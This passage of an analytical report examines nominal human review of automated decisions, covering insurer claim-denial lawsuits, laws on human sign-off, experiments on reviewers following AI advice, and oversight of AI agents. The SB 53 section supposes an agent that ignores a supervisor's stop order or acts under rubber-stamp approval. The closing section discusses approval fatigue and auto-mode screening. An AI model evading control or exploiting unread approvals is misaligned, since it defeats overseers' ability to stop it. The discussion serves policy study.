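One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, a period with about 330 working hours. Even if she had done nothing else in that time, she would have averaged less than 10 seconds per claim. This is much stronger evidence of nominal review than a high agreement rate, because no doctor could carefully read 121,000 files in two months.

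The denials could have been correct even though the reviews were short. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, said the system only identified claims the company had a right to deny. If the list was medically sound, careful doctors would have reached the same result in most cases, but nobody was checking for the exceptions.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, may have been one of them. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

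ProPublica could report these figures because Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna kept these records to manage how fast its staff worked. They later became evidence against the company, which gives other insurers a reason to stop keeping similar records.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), their lawyers allege "superficial rubber-stamping by physicians". The court has allowed two of the three claims to proceed for some of the patients. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), it did so because Cigna requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. In August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The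 court has not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long she will need care in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses it for members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people.

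Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to end their coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because the Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. The judge let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's policies promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true.

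UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly working on continued stays, who can approve coverage but can't deny it. The memorandum says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who decide each case individually without relying on nH Predict.

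| Statement | Source | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced doctors in denying coverage | Patients | Disputed, and the court has left it for later |
| Only doctors deny coverage, without relying on the tool | UnitedHealth | Untested at trial |
| Over 90% of claim denials are reversed on appeal | Patients | Assumed true for the 2025 ruling, not proved |
| Denials of care after hospital more than doubled once naviHealth and nH Predict arrived in 2019 | Senate investigators | Cited by the court when it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents |

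The Senate figure is the best evidence that something changed, but naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time the tool was introduced, so new staff or stricter instructions could have raised the denial rate even if the tool had no effect.

UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. The tool could therefore affect coverage even if no medical director sees its output. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage, independently of the others. A patient who needs 30 days of care then has a 19% chance of losing coverage too early if there are four reviews in that time, and 40% if there are ten. A rule about who signs the denial wouldn't reveal this influence, which resembles upstream filtering.

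Coordinators may also have been under pressure to keep stays close to the prediction. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is under five hours. Potter is a critic of the industry, and the court has made no finding on this target. If the target was enforced as he describes, coordinators had a strong reason to refer patients to a medical director around the predicted date.

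In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about whether it designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions, how its internal AI board oversaw the tool, and how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code or underlying data, but these wouldn't show how staff used the predictions. If the case also reveals how many denials the medical directors signed, dividing their working hours by that number would give an upper limit on the average time they spent reviewing each one.

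The patients want damages for overpaid premiums, among other things. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that policies without the promised review were worth less than the patients paid for them. On this theory, nominal review could cause a loss even for a patient whose claim a careful doctor would also have denied. UnitedHealth has sought permission to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar challenges to prices filed with a regulator.

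The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue as a class. The case is currently due to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026).

### Who signs, and what the signer must examine

California already required that only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care for medical reasons. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) added that an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. This wording would make it hard for an insurer to exempt a tool like PxDx by arguing that it isn't AI. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024).

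The act also requires the signer to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A medical director who signs 50 denials without opening a file would violate this requirement, even if she is qualified to sign them.

But the act sets no minimum review time, and it doesn't require a record of what the reviewer read or stop her from seeing the software's recommendation first. It's also unclear whether she could read an AI summary of the history instead of the history itself. An insurer could nominally comply by adding a checkbox labeled "I have reviewed the clinical record".

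Another provision bars the tool from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset". This may do little to stop tools from treating patients as averages, because almost any predictive model combines group data with facts about the individual. A tool that uses only a patient's age and diagnosis could arguably comply. German legislators removed the word "exclusively" from their rule on address data because of a similar weakness.

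The act's duties apply whenever a health plan uses software to review medical necessity, however much the reviewing doctor relies on it, so adding a reviewer doesn't exempt the plan. The state can inspect the tool, must check compliance during its regular on-site surveys, and can fine a plan for each failure. Written denials sent to the treating doctor must give the responsible reviewer's name and direct phone number, so a reviewer who signs 60,000 denials a month could get a lot of calls.

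Federal rules for Medicare Advantage plans have a similar structure. Since 2024 they have required plans to consider the patient's own history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, and to have a physician or another suitable professional review a medical denial before issuing it. Federal guidance lets plans use algorithms to help with these decisions, but a prediction of how long a patient will stay can't by itself justify ending her coverage. Because the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of these plans, a law like California's probably wouldn't protect the patients in the nH Predict case.

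A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. Its effect depends on when a software recommendation counts as partly making the decision. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, instead requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. This more clearly rules out signing denials in batches, but a regulator would still need evidence of what the director did.

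Both lawsuits rely partly on the insurers' own statements that doctors would decide. An insurer could try to avoid similar contract claims by making its policies vaguer about who reviews what, without changing how it handles medical claims. Patients would then depend more on regulators.

### Why reversal rates don't give the error rate

The 90% reversal rate in the UnitedHealth complaint, often called the tool's "error rate", covers only the denials that patients appealed. Potter reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients did so. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 99,800 denials.

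Patients with strong medical evidence or a persistent doctor are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is higher than the error rate among all denials. The table shows how large the gap could be if appeals were always decided correctly.

| How likely wrongly denied patients are to appeal, compared with rightly denied ones | Share of all denials that are wrong, if 90% of appeals succeed |
|---|---|
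| Half as likely | 95% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 9 times as likely | 50% |
| 81 times as likely | 10% |

The first row is possible too, because the patients who most need care may be too ill to fight for it.

Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans leave nearly as much uncertainty about how many denials were wrong. Potter reports that the plans denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and that over 80% of those appeals succeeded. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6% to about 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were also wrong. Even the lower figure would mean about 307,000 wrongly denied requests.

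A reversal on appeal doesn't always prove that the original denial was a mistake. The patient's doctor may have sent in a missing document, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim wasn't worth contesting. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it pays claims in the late stages of appeal in order to avoid a final ruling. If so, some of its reversals are legal tactics and give little evidence of whether the original denial was correct.

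Because few people appeal, reversals also do little to deter bad denials. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, if an insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims of $350 and all five patients who appeal win, it still keeps $33,250, minus the cost of handling the appeals.

A random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed, would give a better estimate. Independent doctors could review the full files without knowing what the insurer or its software had decided. With 400 files, the estimated error rate would usually be within about five percentage points of the true one. Regulators could compare the error rates for denials signed in seconds and denials that took ten minutes, though they would have to account for differences between the cases.

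## Experiments on whether human review changes decisions

Researchers can test how software affects reviewers' decisions by hiding its output from some reviewers or by making it wrong on purpose. An insurer's files can't replace such experiments, because they don't show what its doctors would have decided without the software. Legislators who require human review presumably hope that reviewers will correct the software when it is wrong and accept its output when it is right, and experiments help to show whether reviewers do so. Review may also give people someone to complain to, but experiments on accuracy don't measure that.

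### The same override rate can help or harm

A reviewer can fail by following wrong advice or by overriding correct advice. These errors need opposite corrections, so guidance that helps a reviewer who follows the AI too often may harm one who overrides it too often.

Suppose software answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Each reviewer in the table overrides it 10 times.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers fixed | Wrong answers followed | Correct answers overridden | Final answers that are right |
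|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at spotting errors | 9 | 11 | 1 | 88 |
| Right in half of her overrides | 5 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Overrides at random | 2 | 18 | 8 | 74 |

All three have an override rate of 10%. On yes/no questions, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, and that gets harder as software improves. If the software gets 95 of 100 answers right, a reviewer who overrides 10 must override at least five correct ones, so accuracy stays at 95% even if she also corrects all five errors.

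### Biased advice about job candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested 528 people in the US, recruited online. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and two others with similar qualifications were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that had different amounts of racial bias.

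These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

| AI advice | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75.0% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25.0% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
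| Recommended only the other group | 0% | 9.3% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them.

The candidates were about equally qualified, so following the AI never meant rejecting a much better one. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can sway choices between similar candidates, but not that people would follow it against strong evidence. Participants also had little chance of noticing the bias, because an AI could plausibly recommend two qualified White candidates for one job without being biased. A reviewer who judges one case at a time doesn't see a pattern that appears only across many decisions. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, though the researchers found no sign that experience made a difference.

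*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a very different result with professionals. In 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played an investment game for money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

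Some of the professionals had no AI. Others had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so their main mistake was overriding it too often.

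The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. A small influence on each decision can have a large effect on a group if it always favours the same side, so reviewers can override a tool often and still let its bias affect their decisions. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

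The two experiments' results may differ because participants had different information. The Americans saw CVs that differed little. The Europeans saw each applicant's age, education, income and interview score, and had just written down which of these mattered to them, so they had their own reasons to disagree with the AI. In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals asked for guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Recruiters rarely get that feedback, since they don't see how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

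### Lenders, recruiters and judges at work

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online, typically for about 30 minutes, and makes the final decision. Across 18,490 loans that the company approved in 2024, the average profit was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. But in about 43% of cases, the officer's involvement made the loan less profitable.

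Officers added more value when they found information the AI didn't have, such as whether a borrower's family would support the business. They added less when they shared a home town with the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at peak hours.

The extra 1,044 yuan per loan doesn't include the cost of the officer's time. It also depends on the assumption that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. This assumption could matter a lot, because the officers approved loans about 27% larger on average, at lower interest rates. The data also leave out everyone the company turned down, and reliance triggers exist largely to protect such people.

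Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also seem to have done better than their software. They search a database for people to contact about a vacancy, and can first look at a list of candidates suggested by AI. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the results for 58,765 vacancies. Recruiters who ignored the suggestions produced lists that treated men and women more equally than the AI's lists did. Those who checked the suggestions and then did their own search did best.

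These recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy, in a database that hid candidates' names, photos and gender. Few employers that use software to save time would review so thoroughly. The recruiters also decided for themselves when to use the suggestions, often based on how hard a vacancy looked, so some of the difference may come from the vacancies rather than the suggestions. Kaya works for Jobindex.

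*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that 90% of the American judges it studied were less accurate than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates weren't significantly different from those of judges without the tool.

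Judges would probably pass most legal tests of meaningful human involvement, because they have legal training, access to the case file and the authority to disagree. Yet most judges in the bail study made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. Such tests can rule out a clerk who clicks "confirm", but they don't identify the minority of reviewers who improve on the software.

Software can also influence people's work when it gives them no decision to override. In a Swiss experiment in 2013 and 2014, 86 caseworkers at job centres received predictions of how long newly unemployed people would take to find work. They saw the predictions for a random half of 3,183 cases. The job centres wanted them to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. Arni and Körtner (2026) report in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* that caseworkers instead put more effort into people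 whom the software expected to find work quickly. Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers did this to avoid blame, because a supervisor might fault them if a client took longer than predicted.

Pay and instructions can affect review too. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acting as lenders were more likely to override an AI when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An employer could therefore provide every explanation the law requires and still pay its reviewers in a way that discourages them from reading them. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's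 advice.

### What earlier research found

Poland's job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that it had 24 questions, each worth up to 8 points. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 in the third, which was for those rated least employable. In practice, people in the third profile lost access to most training and employment programmes.

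Clerks were supposed to make the final decision, but Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that many accepted the computer's result, and that the rules made it difficult to change a profile. Other clerks treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, or adjusted it to what the person wanted.

A clerk could change someone's profile without a formal override, because clerks chose most of the answers from fixed lists during an interview. Someone with 57 points belonged in the second profile, but she got four more points and moved to the third if the clerk recorded that she had registered to get health insurance rather than help finding work. A count of formal overrides would miss this, so a low count could make clerks look more passive than they were.

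Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) recount in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that Poland's government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal found that it violated data protection standards on procedural grounds. The case is good evidence that an advisory tool can end up determining decisions, but it doesn't show whether careful clerks would have chosen better profiles.

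Hoffman, Kahn and Li found managers making the opposite mistake with hiring tests. Their study covered 15 companies and more than 300,000 hires in low-skill service jobs, according to Human Resources Online's *When algorithms outdo recruiters in hiring success rates*. They judged hires by how long they stayed, and managers' own choices left sooner than the test's. This measure could be somewhat unfair to managers, who might reasonably accept a shorter stay from a better worker.

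*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, a human and an AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better one when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI.

In an October 2026 update covering 420 papers on generative AI, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) found that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. If performance follows a bell curve, the average result with AI would beat about 70% of results from humans alone, but only about 36% of results from the better performer. The second comparison uses 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few of the experiments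 tested the AI alone.

The right comparison for a legislator depends on what an organisation would otherwise do. If its staff would decide without AI, giving them AI will probably help. If it would automate the decision, adding a human reviewer may reduce accuracy when the software is better than the reviewer. Rules that depend on reliance mostly affect organisations that would otherwise automate, and as AI improves, more of these organisations will have software that outperforms their reviewers.

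Better AI may also make reviewers less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with lower-quality AI learned to work better with it and improved their performance. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

### Did the law make review weak?

None of these studies or the clinical trials of AI advice tests how a reliance trigger affects review. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed biased advice even though they had no employer trying to avoid a bias audit, so review would probably often be weak even if no law rewarded organisations for faking it. But reviewers in other experiments responded to pay and instructions, so a law that leads employers to change either could well make review better or worse.

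The right remedy depends on why human review is weak. If people are bad at spotting a tool's errors, changing what triggers the law won't make them better at it, and money spent on testing the software may do more good. If employers provide weak review because it is the cheapest way to avoid the law, changing the trigger or the burden of proof could help.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the same organisations before and after a reliance trigger took effect, which few have done. The New York employer study began after the city's law was already in force. The Chinese lender comes closer, because it automated all its decisions from 2021 and brought loan officers back in mid-2023. But it brought them back because of a cap on interest rates and stronger competition, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare its results before and after the change. *Human oversight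 of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

### A study that could find out

Researchers could study the effect of Colorado's new rules by recruiting employers that use the same hiring software in Colorado and in states without such rules. They would collect the software's logs of managers' reviews from before and after the rules take effect.

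Logs can't show whether a manager copied the score, so the researchers would also need test applications. They could take old applications, have independent recruiters judge them without seeing any score, and put them in managers' queues with a randomly chosen high or low score. If managers would interview 70% of these applicants when given high scores and 30% when given low ones, the score determines the decision for at least 40% of them. The researchers would also know which scores were wrong, so they could separately count the wrong scores managers followed and the correct ones they overrode.

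Suppose managers follow 60% of misleading scores in every state before the rule, and afterwards follow 50% in Colorado and 58% elsewhere. This suggests that the rule reduced the rate by 8 percentage points. If human sign-offs in Colorado increase sharply but the rate falls no more than in other states, the rule has probably produced nominal review.

To detect a 10-point effect reliably, the study would need roughly 730 misleading scores in each of the four groups (Colorado and elsewhere, before and after), and more if managers at the same employer behave alike. The test applications should cover the whole range of scores, because child welfare staff in one study disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*).

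The study should also run for several years, because an early improvement in Colorado might fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

If employers refuse to show their managers false scores, they could instead hide the real scores for a random half of applications, as the Swiss job centres did with their predictions. Another model is the experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta, who gave a random half of lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendations. According to Chen and colleagues, the extra freedom was associated with a greater reduction in credit risk.

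Some problems would remain. Employers that volunteer are probably more careful than average. A national employer might also adopt Colorado's procedures everywhere, which would make the rule's effect look smaller than it was.

The UK's reform allows a test in the opposite direction, because it made it much easier for most employers to automate decisions openly. If British employers had been reviewing applications mainly to stay outside the old Article 22, some of them should now be cutting back, while EU employers still have the old incentive. Researchers could compare employers in the UK and the EU that use the same software, and check whether hiring decisions got worse where review declined. If decisions didn't get worse, the review that employers cut had probably been adding little.

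## General-purpose models and AI agents

A hiring tool or a credit score serves one kind of decision, so its developer knows whom it will affect. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT, can write birthday poems, summarise CVs and suggest diagnoses, and its developer usually can't see how people use the answers.

Suppose three managers paste the same CV into a chatbot, ask about the candidate's weaknesses, and get the same answer, "little experience of managing people". One rejects the candidate because of it, another plans an interview question about it, and the third had already written the same thing in her notes. The answer was decisive for only one of them, but the developer can't tell which from three identical conversations. A credit agency has a similar problem, but it knows that its customers lend money and can ask how they use its scores, whereas the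 chatbot's developer may not even know that these users are managers.

It's also harder to say what "decisive" means. The opposite of "accept" is "reject", but a paragraph about someone's career has no single opposite to test a decision against. A manager who dislikes the model's first answer can also keep asking follow-up questions until she gets one she agrees with, and then her agreement with the model shows very little about which influenced the other.

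Small influences add up when many people use one model. If 200,000 managers each consult it on 50 job candidates a year, and its answer changes the outcome for one of them, every manager can truthfully say that she nearly always decides for herself. The model still changes 200,000 outcomes a year. If it tends to describe career breaks unfavourably, many of those changes will hurt people who have taken one.

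Some of the limits on this reliance are law, and others are only company policy:

| Provision | Status in December 2026 | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Law, though high-risk duties for listed uses start in December 2027 | Whether a system for a sensitive use counts as high-risk |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Which dangers from the largest models count as catastrophic |
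| Use policies | Company terms, to which some laws give legal effect | Which uses a developer forbids |
| Approval settings for agents | Company product choices | When a person has to approve an action |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Voluntary company policy | When the company plans extra precautions |

Predictions about how companies will respond are mostly inferences from hiring, credit and insurance, because these provisions are new and there is little direct evidence.

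### The AI Act's exemption for systems that don't influence decisions

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. A system intended for one of these uses normally counts as "high-risk", so its provider (the act's word for the developer) has to manage its risks, document it and design it for human oversight.

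Article 6(3) contains an exemption that works much like a reliance trigger. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must also show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
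- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepares material for an assessment

BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* gives examples of work that may qualify, such as summarising documents, improving their language and detecting duplicates.

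A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means using software to evaluate personal characteristics, such as someone's work performance or finances. Software that scores CVs almost certainly does this, so its provider gains nothing if employers give the score only 49% of the weight. That makes the exemption much less useful to hiring vendors than New York's test of relative weight.

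Summaries are harder to classify, as they are in Colorado. A general-purpose model can produce a neutral list of the candidate's jobs or an evaluation of the candidate, depending on what the manager asks, and only the evaluation is likely to count as profiling.

#### Adding a human doesn't change the classification

The Commission published draft guidelines on the exemption on 19 May 2026. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes their statement that a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026) explains that classification follows the purpose the provider intends, and a tool for ranking applicants still has that purpose if a person confirms the ranking.

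Human involvement may still help a provider argue that the system does only limited or preparatory work, according to the law firm Freshfields. But if a system is high-risk, human oversight is one of the duties, not a way to avoid them. A provider therefore has little reason to add a nominal reviewer and more reason to describe the system's task as narrowly as possible.

Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, suggests that some companies have done something like this. It warns that regulators may disagree with teams that have recorded a system as outside the rules because it "only ranks, filters, or prepares inputs for a human decision".

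The guidelines also cover systems that a company builds from separate components. For example, one component might extract facts from CVs, another rank the applicants and a third draft the rejection letters. The first and third might seem harmless on their own. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* says that regulators would assess these components as one system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same approach applies to AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

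#### The provider's self-assessment

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show regulators the assessment if they ask.

The AI Act reverses the incentive to leave weights unrecorded, because a provider that wants the exemption has to write down why its system's output doesn't matter much before anyone complains. The provider can still write a false assessment, but regulators can compare it with the provider's advertising. For example, a company would have trouble explaining why it told the Commission that its tool only organises applications but told customers that it finds the best candidates.

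The exemption survived this year's changes to the act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Its main effect here is to delay the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Secure Privacy gives 2 December 2027 as the relevant date for classification under the draft guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes that the amendments also changed the registration duty. According to Secure Privacy, however, the exemption still involves a documented assessment and a public database.

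The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may not intend it for any listed purpose. Article 25 of the act partly addresses this by treating a company that turns such a chatbot into, for example, a screening tool as the provider of a high-risk system. It's less clear what happens when one manager asks a chatbot about one CV without telling her employer.

### California's SB 53 and the nominal supervisor

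SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Human involvement doesn't affect which developers the law covers. Human oversight matters only in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which helps determine which dangers developers must address.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

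- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes exclusions, such as harm that the model didn't materially contribute to.

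Suppose an agent attacks a power company's network and causes $2 billion in damage. The business running the agent had assigned an employee to supervise it, but she approved every step without reading any. The word "meaningful" suggests that her approvals wouldn't take the attack outside the definition. But the definition doesn't explain the word, so a court might borrow from privacy law and ask whether she had the information, time and authority to stop the agent.

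The table applies the definition to this and other incidents, assuming each causes more than $1 billion in damage.

| Incident | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent attacks a network and nobody is watching | Yes, as unsupervised conduct |
| A supervisor approves every step of the attack unread | Probably, as unsupervised conduct |
| A criminal understands and directs every step | Not unless the model also evaded someone's control |
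| A supervisor orders the agent to stop and it carries on | Yes, as evading control |
| A model gives a closely supervised team expert help with a biological weapon | Yes, because supervision doesn't matter for weapons |

The third row looks odd because the model does just as much damage when a criminal directs it carefully. The legislature was presumably thinking of models that act alone, and ordinary criminal law already applies to a person who directs one. But a developer that read the definition narrowly could leave closely supervised attacks out of its risk assessment, even though its model made them possible.

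A developer can't do the same with attacks that have a nominal supervisor, because it has to assess foreseeable risks before anything happens, when there is no particular supervisor to examine. If a million people use its agent and 1% of them approve actions without reading them, the developer can foresee that 10,000 people aren't really supervising the agent. One customer's assurance that a person was in charge wouldn't change that.

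The reliance wording also matters less for general-purpose models than in hiring law. An employer can avoid a bias audit if its recruiters actually make the decisions, but a developer covered by SB 53 stays covered however well its customers supervise the model. The developer therefore gains much less from arguing about oversight.

### Forbidding a use on paper

A developer can also forbid certain uses in its terms. Colorado's chatbot exclusion gives such a ban legal effect, and the AI Act nearly does the same because a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider defines.

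A developer can ban a use in one sentence, but the ban, like a credit agency's contract terms, is weak evidence of what customers do. At this scale, even rare violations could add up. If people have a billion conversations a week with a chatbot and one in 100,000 includes a request to choose between job candidates, that makes 10,000 forbidden requests a week. The developer could estimate the number by having software classify a sample of conversations. But knowing about the requests would make it harder for the developer to say that it didn't intend the use, so the law may give it a reason not to look, as with the makers of exempt medical software.

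Developers have decent reasons not to look too closely at how people use their models. Many people would object to a company searching their conversations for signs of a hiring decision, and the search would produce false alarms, since a manager may ask for a comparison of two candidates only to prepare her interview questions. A developer can instead train its model to decline forbidden requests, which doesn't require knowing how much the user would have relied on the answer. But models don't yet decline these requests reliably, as the test of two models against the FDA's limits for exempt software showed.

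### Four hundred approvals a day

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, runs commands and changes a program, sometimes for hours. One common safeguard is to require a person's approval before the agent acts.

If an agent takes 400 actions a day and its user spends 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 100 minutes a day. Fifteen seconds is enough to read a short command, but often not enough to work out what it will do to a large program. Spending a minute on each action would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the user runs five such agents, even 15-second approvals take more than 8 hours.

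She will probably speed up. At two seconds each, the 400 approvals take about 13 minutes, and the log still records that a human approved everything. This is the same nominal review as in the cost model, except that the user may have no law to avoid and may just want to finish her work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts.

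Careful users could also have a 97% approval rate. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 97% of them are, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. As with recruiters, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether someone checks everything or nothing.

A better test is whether human approval catches more harmful actions than the alternative. Anthropic compared human approval with "auto mode", in which software screens the agent's actions instead of the user approving each one. It found that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and then made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program.

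#### Why fewer approvals can mean better attention

Anthropic's February 2026 study of its agents' users supports the same conclusion. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and Blockchain News reports that this rises above 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every action in advance and started watching for signs of trouble.

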